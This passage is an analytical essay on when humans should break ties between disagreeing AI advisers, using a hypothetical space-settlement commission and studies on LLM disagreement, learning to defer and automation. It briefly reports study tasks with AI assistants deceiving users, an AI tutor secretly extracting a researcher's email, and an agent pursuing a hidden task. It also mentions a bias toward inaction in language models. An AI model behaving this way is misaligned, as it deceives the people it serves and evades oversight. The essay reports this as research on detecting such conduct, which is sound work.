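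Greater agreement doesn't always mean a better question. An instruction to answer "no" in every unclear case would produce more agreement, but the answers might no longer measure what the researchers wanted to know. Similarly, if the commission replaced "Is this charter acceptable?" with "Does this charter meet current legal standards?", all three advisers might say yes, but the commission would have dropped the moral question it needed to answer.

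Someone who knows the question's purpose therefore has to clarify it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to revise a codebook for tutoring transcripts. Six models from different developers used the codebook to classify tutors' remarks into 30 categories, such as giving a hint or praising effort. When another model rewrote the codebook using only the six models' disagreements, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.4% to 53.1%. Accuracy rose to 64.9% with a codebook rewritten after two experts had labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their choices.

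That was better than the 57.8% the models reached with a codebook the same experts had revised by hand over six months. Each expert spent only about three hours on the disputed remarks, but they had already learned the material during those six months. People new to the subject might need much longer.

Letting the advisers argue about the meaning looks less promising. A preliminary test by He and colleagues used 336 remarks the two experts had first labelled differently. Each expert's label was given to a separate copy of GPT-4o, an older model, and the two copies debated. Only 52% of the debates ended on the label that the experts later agreed on. Newer models might do better, but even a model that argues well may lack information about what the institution meant by its question.

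### The pattern of disagreement

The size of a split is some indication of how hard the question is. A study by He and colleagues compared the majority answers of three models with the experts' agreed labels on 825 remarks. Accuracy generally fell as disagreement grew, from unanimous answers to two-to-one splits to three different answers. In the main study, the six models had an F1 score of 0.66 on the ten categories where they disagreed least and 0.30 on the ten where they disagreed most. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

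The two research groups interpret such results differently. He and colleagues treat the experts' agreed label as the right answer, so for them a split is a warning of error. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right answer, so advisers can split without anyone making a mistake. On a question of population ethics, the commission can't tell from the count of recommendations alone whether an adviser has made a mistake or the question has no single right answer.

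The advisers' reasons may help. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, asked five AI agents whether a website should keep or remove each of 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset. A program scored how similar the agents' written reasons were, and counted the agents as agreeing if at least four gave the same answer. Combining the two measures gives four patterns:

| Agents' reasons | Agents' answers | Number of comments | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
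|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak suggest that similar reasons leading to different answers may be a sign of conflicting values. For example, all three advisers might discuss both the danger of waiting and the permanence of the charter, but weigh them differently. If one adviser discussed only asteroids and another only population ethics, the commission might suspect that each had overlooked something. It could then ask again with both subjects in the question.

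They used the patterns to predict which comments were in the quarter that divided human raters most. The patterns scored 0.72 on AUROC, the scale used earlier to compare warning signs, where guessing scores 0.5. A measure based only on how the agents voted scored 0.66, and comparing the agents' reasons without their votes scored 0.68.

The improvement is modest, and it may not come from the distinction that matters most to the commission, which is whether agents who split gave similar or different reasons. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, by Wawer and Chudziak, reports an earlier test on 600 comments with a different model. Among comments that split the agents, human disagreement averaged 0.81 when the agents' reasons were similar and 0.76 when they were different. The gap was not statistically significant.

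The method also predicts that people will disagree without explaining why. In one comment, the writer complained that unnamed people had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The agents that focused on harm and community norms favored removing it, while those that focused on free expression and the law favored keeping it. More context might have settled this apparent conflict of values, because the comment didn't make clear who was being attacked.

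The study is also limited because all five agents were the same model, GPT-5.4 Nano, with different prompts. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five the same prompt, the four patterns were no better than a simple comparison of reasons. The disagreement that made the method useful came from the roles the researchers assigned, but a commission with three separately built advisers would want to know how the models themselves differ.

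Those differences could be larger on a panel of different models. He and colleagues had four models classify the 825 tutoring remarks, with and without instructions to imitate one of the two experts. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between different personas of the same model ranged from 0.68 to 0.90. Agreement between different models with the same persona ranged from only 0.48 to 0.64. A panel made from one model would therefore probably miss many of the splits that a panel from several developers would show, and Wawer and Chudziak's patterns may not mean the same thing on a panel from several developers.

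### Equal options and options on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which people usually assume are the only three. Her case begins with the small-improvement argument, which other philosophers had already used.

Suppose you compare the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither is better. Someone then offers you a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea, which you prefer to the original. If the coffee and the original tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would have to be better than the coffee, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But you may still judge that the more fragrant tea is no better than the coffee. If so, the coffee and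 the original tea were not equally good.

This alone doesn't establish parity, because the two drinks might be impossible to compare. The philosopher Joseph Raz drew that conclusion from similar cases. Chang replies that Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, whom she calls Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could run from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks one such small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics answer that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but eventually no heap is left.

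The commission can use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are equal. Suppose an adviser reports that neither approving the charter nor waiting is better. The commission then adds to the second option a small grant for research on population ethics during the wait, and checks that the adviser prefers waiting with the grant to waiting without it. If the adviser now recommends waiting over approval, the original options may have been equal. If it still finds neither option better, and is right about that, the original options were not exactly equal, which makes tossing a coin harder to justify.

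The commission has to run this test on each adviser separately. If two advisers firmly favour approval and one firmly favours waiting, a small grant will leave the split unchanged, but only because the advisers disagree about facts or values. The commission also has to allow "neither is better" as an answer, because an adviser that must choose between "approve" and "wait" will pick one even if it has no good reason to.

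Some philosophers think the test reveals only ignorance. Donald Regan has defended the view that one option is always better or the two are equal, even when we can't tell which. If you don't know whether the coffee or the tea is better, you may still not know after the tea is slightly improved. The two could even be exactly equal without your knowing it. Chang answers that people are in a good position to know how two drinks taste to them, so it is hard to see what they are missing.

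That answer is much weaker for the charter. If an adviser is unsure whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 1%, a small research grant would not change its recommendation, whatever the true value of the options. The test can therefore show that an adviser doesn't consider the options equal, but it can't distinguish parity from ordinary uncertainty. The commission should look for missing facts before concluding that the options are on a par.

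Others, including John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. "Better" may have a blurred boundary, like "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that approval is better than waiting. Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by choosing where to draw the line, whereas choosing arbitrarily between two careers seems to leave something unresolved. A defender of vagueness can reply that the career choice feels different only because more depends on it.

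The dispute affects what the commission should do next. If the advisers are ignorant, it should investigate, and waiting is more attractive because it leaves time to learn. If "better" is vague, more research may not help, and somebody has to decide what counts as better. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks people can commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it, rather than pick arbitrarily.

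Chang applies this view to AI in "Human in the Loop!", a chapter in the collection *AI Morality* (2024). She criticises the assumption in AI design that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and argues that systems should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. This is a reason to let people working without AI break a tie even if they are no more accurate than AI. If neither option is better, there is no better answer to find, but people can still decide what to stand for.

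The argument is more convincing for personal choices than for the charter. Someone who commits to a career has to live with the result, but the twelve people on the unassisted body would mostly be making a commitment on behalf of settlers who have not been born. Chang's view may explain why a human should make the choice, but it doesn't show that these twelve have the authority to make it for everyone else.

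## When does a human tiebreaker make decisions more accurate?

When AI advisers disagree on a question that has a right answer, a human tiebreaker improves accuracy only if they choose correctly more often than the institution would by following one of its advisers. How good the human must be depends on how accurate the advisers are and whether anyone knows which of them is better.

### Two equally good advisers

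The simplest panel has two AI advisers who answer a yes-or-no question and a human who decides when they disagree. Each adviser is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. When the advisers disagree, the human is right with probability *q*. This is probably lower than the human's accuracy on all questions, since the questions that divide AI advisers tend to be hard for people too.

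Both advisers are right with probability *p*². They split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the human gets a fraction *q* of those splits right. The accuracy of the whole rule is therefore

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

The first *p* on the right-hand side is the accuracy of one adviser alone, so the rest is what the human adds. This contribution is positive if *q* is above one half and negative if *q* is below it.

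If two advisers are each right 90% of the time, they split on 18% of questions. A human who gets 60% of the splits right raises accuracy from 90% to 91.8%. At 50%, accuracy stays at 90%, and at 40% it falls to 88.2%. Even a perfect tiebreaker can only raise accuracy to 99%, because both advisers are wrong on the other 1% of questions, which never reach the human.

The rule always gives the same answer as a majority vote of three in which the human votes on every question. Two advisers who agree already have a majority, and when they split, the human's vote decides. The institution therefore gets the accuracy of a three-way vote while the human works on only 18% of the questions. If the human is also right 90% of the time, independently of the advisers, that accuracy is 97.2%.

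### Unequal advisers and larger panels

A human tiebreaker who is right slightly more than half the time can make decisions less accurate if one adviser is better than the other. Suppose two advisers make errors independently and are right 95% and 85% of the time. Only the better adviser is right on 14.25% of questions (0.95 × 0.15), and only the weaker one is right on 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). The better adviser is therefore right in 77% of disagreements, and the human has to beat that figure to improve on always following the better adviser. If the human is right in 60% of disagreements, overall accuracy is 91.9%, compared with 95% from following the better adviser every time.

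The bar rises quickly as the gap between the advisers grows, even if their average accuracy stays at 90%:

| Accuracy of the two advisers | Questions on which they split | Accuracy the human must beat on splits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 18.0% | 50% |
| 92% and 88% | 18.1% | 61% |
| 95% and 85% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 99% and 81% | 19.6% | 96% |

These bars assume that the institution knows which adviser is better. If it doesn't, it can only pick one at random, which gives 90% accuracy on average in every row. Any human who is right in more than half of the splits improves on that. This lower bar may be the fair one for the settlement charter, because there is no record of the advisers' accuracy on long-term moral questions. But without such a record, nobody knows whether the humans are right even that often.

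The space settlement commission has three advisers and requires unanimity, so it refers two-to-one splits to people working without AI. If the advisers are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the side with two votes is also right with probability *p*. The people deciding these splits must therefore be right more often than *p* to improve on the majority, a higher threshold than for an even split. When *p* is 80%, following the majority gives 89.6% accuracy overall. Referring the splits to people who get 70% of them right gives 84.8%, which is better than a single adviser but worse than following the majority.

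A group may reach a level of accuracy that none of its members could reach alone. If twelve people vote independently, each is right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles any six-six tie, the group is right about 75% of the time. But if each member is right only 47% of the time, the group is right only about 42% of the time. Adding people to the group working without AI therefore helps only if they are right more than half the time on the questions it receives.

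### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues compared the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides when the first person and an AI system disagree, with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were doctors looking at skin lesions or colonoscopy videos. Others judged whether a hotel review was fake, a video was a deepfake, a news headline was true, a beer or book review was positive, or an offender would be arrested again.

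For each case, Berger and colleagues applied the tree to every pair of people who had judged that case without AI. They compared the results with the answers of people who had received AI advice on the same cases.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on beer reviews, which is too small to matter, to 6.6 points on fake hotel reviews. A supplementary table gives a tiebreak rate of 20% for colonoscopies judged by experts, below the minimum of 22% in the main results.

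In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's advice, such as highlighted words in a review. The tree was more accurate than these participants in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all on the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy were six percentage points more accurate than the tree.

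If everyone's errors were independent, those accuracies would give the tree about 70%, 17 points less than the AI alone. The tree did poorly because half of the cases went to the second person, whose accuracy was close to chance.

Accuracy also depended heavily on who broke the tie. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by how accurate they were without advice. The tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the top third, depending on how good the first person was, but did one to three points worse when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the ties, as a hospital might with its senior doctors. The commission would like to do the same, but it has no test scores to identify the best judges of population ethics.

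### What happened in the ties

The 4.45-point gain could mean that the tiebreakers were good or that people used AI advice badly. The ties help distinguish between these explanations.

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. These disagreements included 21% of all cases where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong. The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. By contrast, people who received advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

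The last column of this table combines those rounded averages, so its values could be off by a point or two. Berger and colleagues do not report these values.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person decides without AI | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| The first person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% | 52% |
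| Always follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Always follow the first person | 0% | 100% | 38% |

The tiebreakers were about ten points more accurate than people with advice, which accounts for most of the tree's advantage. But they did no better than a rule of always siding with the AI, because in every 100 cases they corrected about six wrong AI answers and overturned about six right ones. On these figures, the whole tree would be right about 77% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

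The direct comparison with AI alone fits this estimate. Berger and colleagues found that where people with advice did worse than the AI, the tree narrowed the gap, and where they did better than the AI, the tree did better still. So the tree was more accurate than the AI in some datasets and less accurate in others, as one would expect if the two were about equal on average.

The group's earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It tested the method on six datasets, five of which the later study did not use. The method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was consistently less accurate than the machine alone, even with the machine's settings chosen to suit the method. This was also true on the two datasets of geopolitical forecasts,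 and forecasting is the most like a judgment about the long-term future of all these tasks.

According to that paper's accuracy formula, if everyone errs independently and both people are equally accurate, the tree beats an AI that is right 90% of the time only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, each person must be right more than 91% of the time. Shared errors raise the requirement further. A tiebreaker who improves accuracy alongside today's AI systems could therefore reduce it as those systems improve.

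When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 17 points less accurate than a person working alone, because the AI's wrong answer stood whenever either person made the same mistake. That is a weakness in a rule meant to protect people from AI errors. The tree was still more accurate on average, because it was 16 points more accurate when the AI was right, which happened more than three times as often. An institution that cares most about rare AI failures might prefer people working alone, even if its average accuracy would be lower.

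Average accuracy also gives equal weight to approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one, which makes it a poor fit for a charter that nobody can undo. Berger and colleagues show that the machine can be set so that the tree makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Suppose two people each approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, independently. If the machine always rejects, a plan passes only when both people approve it, so 64% of good plans and 4% of bad ones pass. If the machine always approves, one person's approval is enough, and the figures rise to 96% and 36%.

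A cautious AI adviser would have the same effect on a panel of two. If it almost never recommends approval, a plan needs the support of both the other adviser and the human body. The commission could arrange this by counting an adviser's answer as "approve" only when its confidence is very high. It might also happen by accident, given the bias toward inaction that researchers have found in language models.

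### From known answers to moral questions

These results come from panels where the first pair in the tree includes a person, so at least one person has chosen every final answer. But when the first pair is two AI advisers and they agree, no person has looked at the question. Two AI systems are also likely to disagree on different questions from those that divide a person and an AI, and these data don't show whether people would do better or worse than 62% on them.

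The tiebreaker in the tree was one person who spent a short time on a case. The commission's twelve people would have the evidence and time to discuss it, which could make them more accurate. However, the AI systems in the ten datasets were right between 52% and 87% of the time, and several were simple statistical models or older language models. If the AI advisers were more accurate, the same people would correct fewer errors and overturn more right answers.

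The largest difference is that all these cases had known answers. A biopsy showed whether a lesion was cancerous, and arrest records showed whether an offender had been arrested again. Berger and colleagues needed those answers to calculate that tiebreakers were right 71% or 47% of the time. No comparable test can show whether the charter's theory of population ethics is right, so the commission can't calculate *q* for its own body.

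The commission could partly measure whether the twelve people make its decisions more accurate. Whether to wait depends partly on the chance of a catastrophe, so the commission could give its advisers old forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known and see how often the twelve people are right when the advisers split. A good score would support letting the twelve settle disagreements about danger, but it would be little evidence of good judgment about what makes a future worth having.

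### Choosing between humans and AI by confidence

The commission also plans to refer questions on which its advisers report low confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with one model, GPT-5-mini, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their questions covered science, fact-checking, logic puzzles, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The model answered each question 20 times, and three people answered it separately.

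On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the three people 49.9%. Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of using the human answer when the model's confidence was low, some of which also considered the people's confidence. The best reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. They estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

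There was little to gain, because the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A separate analysis covered 122 test questions on which the model was least confident, roughly those that would go to people if low model confidence triggered referral. The model was right on 37.7% of them, and the people's majority answer was right on 35.2%. Referring them all would have produced about three fewer correct answers. Using both sets of confidence scores to choose between the two answers case by case reached 41.8%, and choosing the correct answer whenever either was right would have reached 53.3%. With so few questions, none of the differences between the majority answers and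 the alternatives was statistically significant.

The participants were not specialists, which probably lowered their scores on advanced science. Xu and colleagues also allowed them to search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so their scores are an uncertain guide to how people would do without AI.

The type of question may be a better guide than confidence to who should decide. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get something from the user. People noticed when it steered the conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. An institution that knew of such a pattern could send each kind of case to whoever handles it better. But a one-off moral question has no earlier cases from which to learn the pattern.

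The study also includes a case where voting made decisions slightly less accurate. Participants had to judge whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, using transcripts in which it might be carrying out a hidden task. Individuals were right 43.8% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the majority of three was right 42.2% of the time. The drop amounts to only about one transcript, but its direction matches the arithmetic for the group of twelve.

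*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, gave people a better chance by using 3,957 questions that were hard for AI, on tasks such as spotting deception, bias and unsafe plans. Groups of three people, voting without discussion, were right 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% of Anthropic's Sonnet model. Only the group was right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Accuracy would have been 78.0% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either was right.

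None of the methods they tried consistently came close to that. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, the best method for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone. Even this comparison favored the methods, because Shi and colleagues picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results. People and AI seem able to correct many of each other's errors, but confidence scores rarely show when to switch from one to the other.

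The same study gives some support for having human tiebreakers work without AI. On questions Sonnet got wrong, groups without AI help were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three possible answers from the model, with a short reason for each, were right only 20.6% of the time. The groups with AI help did better on questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy was about the same, but they were much less useful for catching its mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the AI help may explain part of the difference. Even without help, the groups missed nearly two-thirds of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

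## Does the rule send the hardest questions to the least-informed body?

One of the main objections to an unassisted tiebreak is that it gives the hardest questions to the people with the least help in answering them. The argument has three premises:

1. AI advisers split mainly on hard questions.
2. The unassisted body knows less than the advisers do.
3. A hard question should go to whoever is most likely to judge it well.

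The conclusion that questions that split the AI advisers should not go to the unassisted body also depends on the assumption that people who know less will judge worse.

Advisers do mostly split on hard questions, as the studies of tutoring transcripts and political texts showed. But they can also split over a badly worded question, or over two options so close that either would do. And some questions are hard for AI but easier for people. In some transcripts, for example, people noticed an AI tutor steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address.

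No twelve people have read as much as a large language model, but people sometimes know things about a case that the model doesn't. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) assume this in *Predict Responsibly*, their paper on when a model should pass a case to a person. A doctor, for instance, can order more tests. The space settlement commission gives its twelve people the same evidence as its AI advisers, so they start without this advantage. They would gain it if they could question witnesses or knew something about the commission's purposes that nobody had written down.

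The third premise is difficult to dispute when a question has a right answer and only accuracy matters. Even then, "hard" has to mean harder for the advisers than for the people who would replace them.

### Doubt alone does not justify a referral

Under the basic form of Chow's rule, a machine passes a case to someone else whenever its chance of error is too high. Madras and colleagues use the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, to explain why this can go wrong. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would do better with the model's doubtful answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

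The same reasoning applies to bias. If a judge treats one group unfairly, Madras and colleagues would have a less biased model refer fewer of that group's cases to the judge. The commission might have a similar problem, because its twelve members could favour their own generation over settlers not yet born.

Their alternative is called *learning to defer*. A program learns from past cases where the person tends to do better than the model, and refers cases on that basis. The earlier cost rule, with the body's errors included, can express this if its probabilities describe one particular question. Let *A* be the chance that the panel's answer is right and *B* the chance that the body's answer would be right. With *E* as the cost of a wrong answer and *R* as the cost of a referral, the institution should refer the question when

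*B* − *A* > *R*/*E*.

Suppose *R*/*E* is 5%. If the panel has a 60% chance of being right and the body has a 55% chance, the institution should keep the panel's answer. If the panel has a 90% chance and the body has a 97% chance, the institution should refer the question, even though the panel is much more reliable than in the first case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when there is no referral cost, the best rule refers a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

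*B* is hard to find. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs a sample of cases with both the expert's answers and the correct answers. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could stand in for data from one person, because people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. Neither approach helps with population ethics, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

An institution without this information can only assume that the body is about equally good on every question. Madras and colleagues show that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older kind of rule, based only on the model. A fixed trigger for an unassisted tiebreak depends on a similar assumption, and could fail badly if the questions that divide the advisers are also the ones people find hardest.

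Some mistakes can also be worse than others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in terms of expected losses, so a less accurate body can be the better choice. Suppose the commission faces 100 disputed charters, half of them bad. Following the majority of the advisers leads to 30 mistakes, including 10 approvals of bad charters. The body makes 40 mistakes but approves only 2 bad charters. If, as before, each wrong approval causes a loss of 10,000 units and each wrong decision to wait causes a loss of 10, the advisers' mistakes cause a total loss of 100,200 units and the body's cause 20,380.

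But this is a weak argument for the body. A standing instruction to wait would delay all 50 good charters, at a loss of only 500 units. If the commission mainly wants to avoid irreversible mistakes, it can choose a cautious default without asking twelve people to judge each case.

### What happens when the expert is worse

An experiment by Soen and colleagues shows how much the expert's quality matters. One neural network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and was right 67.6% of the time. It could refer photographs to a second network, which acted as the expert. The researchers trained one version of the expert on all the training photographs. Two other versions saw every training photograph of a dog, but only 4% or 2% of the rest.

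The table gives the overall accuracy when the first network refers the photographs it is least confident about.

| Share referred | Fully trained expert | Expert with 4% of non-dog photographs | Expert with 2% of non-dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 70.9% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| 75% | 70.8% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| 90% | 70.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% |
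| All | 70.8% | 43.1% | 34.1% |

With the fully trained expert, referring half the photographs was slightly more accurate than using either network alone. With the weaker experts, accuracy fell steadily as the first network referred more photographs. The first network and its measure of confidence were the same in all three columns, so the difference came from the expert.

Low confidence identified photographs that the first network was more likely to get wrong. With the weakest expert, referring the quarter with the lowest confidence gave 62.9% accuracy, whereas referring a random quarter would have given 59.2%. But even on the lowest-confidence quarter, the expert was right about 19 percentage points less often than the first network, so referring those photographs made the results worse.

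Soen and colleagues also tried methods that learn to predict where the expert will do better. One reached 65.4% when it had to refer a quarter of the photographs to the weakest expert, better than using confidence alone but still worse than referring nothing. A fixed quota forces the system to refer cases even when the expert is unlikely to help.

The experiment exaggerates the danger for a panel of people, because Soen and colleagues deliberately deprived the weaker experts of training. People may be much closer to the advisers in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found people almost as accurate as the model on the questions where it was least confident, and the tiebreakers in the hybrid confirmation tree did about as well as the AI on disputed cases.

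### Referred cases can make people less accurate

Research on referral often assumes that people judge referred cases as well as they would judge the same cases in any other setting. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. It first showed that a model can refer a very uneven mix of cases. In one chest X-ray dataset, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the model referred a tenth of the X-rays, it referred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class, depending on the method.

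They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. The images came from a pool that a model had referred. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% that were not smooth. All the groups had the same instructions, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most. They correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when most of the images were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Raw accuracy across all images was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the other two. However, the test for an overall difference between the groups was not significant, probably because people in the skewed groups did better on the rare kind, although they saw too few of those images to make up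 for their mistakes on the common kind.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of answers. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the skewed groups were more often wrong when they switched. They may have been like students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen "B" four times in a row. The analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the drop in accuracy.

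An unassisted body could face the same pressure if the advisers share a bias toward inaction. The advisers might agree to wait on weak plans and split on good ones, so most of the plans they refer would deserve approval. A body that had approved nine plans in a row might reject the tenth to seem balanced. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because the body would discuss a few questions at length rather than classify 150 images alone. A simple precaution, which Pesenti and colleagues also suggest, is to warn people that referred cases may not be evenly distributed.

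### Lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an influential paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets less practice at controlling the process but still has to take over when something unusual happens, and doing so may take more skill than the ordinary work did.

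Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated system often have skills from when they did the work by hand, but their successors won't. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

The unassisted body would have the same problem if the AI panel worked well. At the 8% referral rate calculated earlier for a four-of-five rule, a commission that handles 25 questions a year would refer about two of them to the body. The first members might have spent careers making such decisions, but later members might have no experience beyond those few cases.

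Bainbridge's remedies included regular periods of manual control and simulator training. The commission could similarly give the body practice by having it decide some questions the panel has already settled. That would use some of the human time the rule is meant to save.

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when an automatic system passes a problem to people who are not ready for it. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, described the accident in its final report (2012). On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its computers compared airspeed readings from separate sensors. At about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the sensors, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, in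 which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Neither had trained for unreliable airspeed readings or for flying by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

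The computers had correctly detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable. As with a panel of advisers, this did not mean the people taking over could do better. The crew also knew little about why they suddenly had control. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots no longer understood what the aircraft was doing.

The comparison with the commission is limited because the pilots had minutes to act in a noisy cockpit at night, whereas twelve people considering a charter could take months. Other crews had kept control after similar failures, so a sudden handover does not always end badly. The case is better evidence for training people and explaining why a question has been referred to them than for keeping them out of the decision.

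### When knowing less may not matter

The objection is much weaker when the advisers disagree about values. Knowing more about asteroids or rocket engines wouldn't enable them to judge how bad a mistaken theory of population ethics would be. If the question is what people are willing to stand for, the advisers' greater knowledge gives them no clear right to answer it. The same is true when two options are on a par, because there is no better answer to find.

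But knowledge is relevant to values too. Someone new to population ethics might support totalism until they learned that it can favour enormous numbers of barely happy lives. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could also argue that some judges are better than others at discovering them, so the objection would apply to values as well.

When the advisers disagree about both facts and values, the commission could stipulate the disputed facts for the body, just as it could for the advisers. It could tell the twelve people to assume a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and ask only whether approving the charter is justified despite that risk. They would still need to understand the choice, but they wouldn't have to estimate the risk.

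Another reply is that a split gives us less reason to trust the advisers. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Each of three advisers is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% of the time on hard ones, and they make errors independently. They split on 14% of the easy questions and 74% of the hard ones, so 84% of split questions are hard. The majority is right on only about 61% of split questions, while each adviser is right on 75% of all questions.

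People who are right on 65% of those questions would improve on the majority, even though a typical adviser averages 75% over all questions. This argument covers splits over facts as well as values, and it is most convincing when equally good advisers divide evenly, because the institution then has no better guide than a coin toss. It also applies to some extent when all the advisers report low confidence. However, the argument only lowers the standard people have to meet. If they are right on just 55% of the split questions, the institution should still follow the majority.

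The third reply is that people working without AI can still gather information. The body could hear from engineers, historians and philosophers, read records, visit a test site and take a year to decide. Courts do something similar when judges without scientific training hear expert witnesses. This reply is most useful when AI advisers disagree because a fact is missing or the question is unclear, since people can look for the fact or ask what the question means. When the disagreement is about values, witnesses can also help by explaining what each theory implies.

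Human experts may use AI in their own work, which makes it difficult to separate human evidence from AI advice. A climate scientist might use an AI model to summarise papers or write code. If the commission excluded every expert who had ever used AI, it could lose most of the relevant evidence. It could instead ask witnesses to say where they used AI and to testify only to claims they can defend and check without it. This would reduce AI's influence but not remove it.

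None of these replies helps much with a factual dispute that only AI systems can investigate. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a simulation of the ships' engines is reliable, and no human expert can check it in the time available. Asking twelve people to vote would add little. The commission should pay for another test or wait, and ask the body to vote only if a choice about values remains.

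### What may the body see?

The strictest approach is to show the body only the question and the evidence. AI could still influence the decision, because an AI system might write the question or select the evidence. For example, an AI-drafted summary that described the charter as "a chance to protect humanity" could sway the body before it met. People should therefore prepare the material, or at least check it against the original records.

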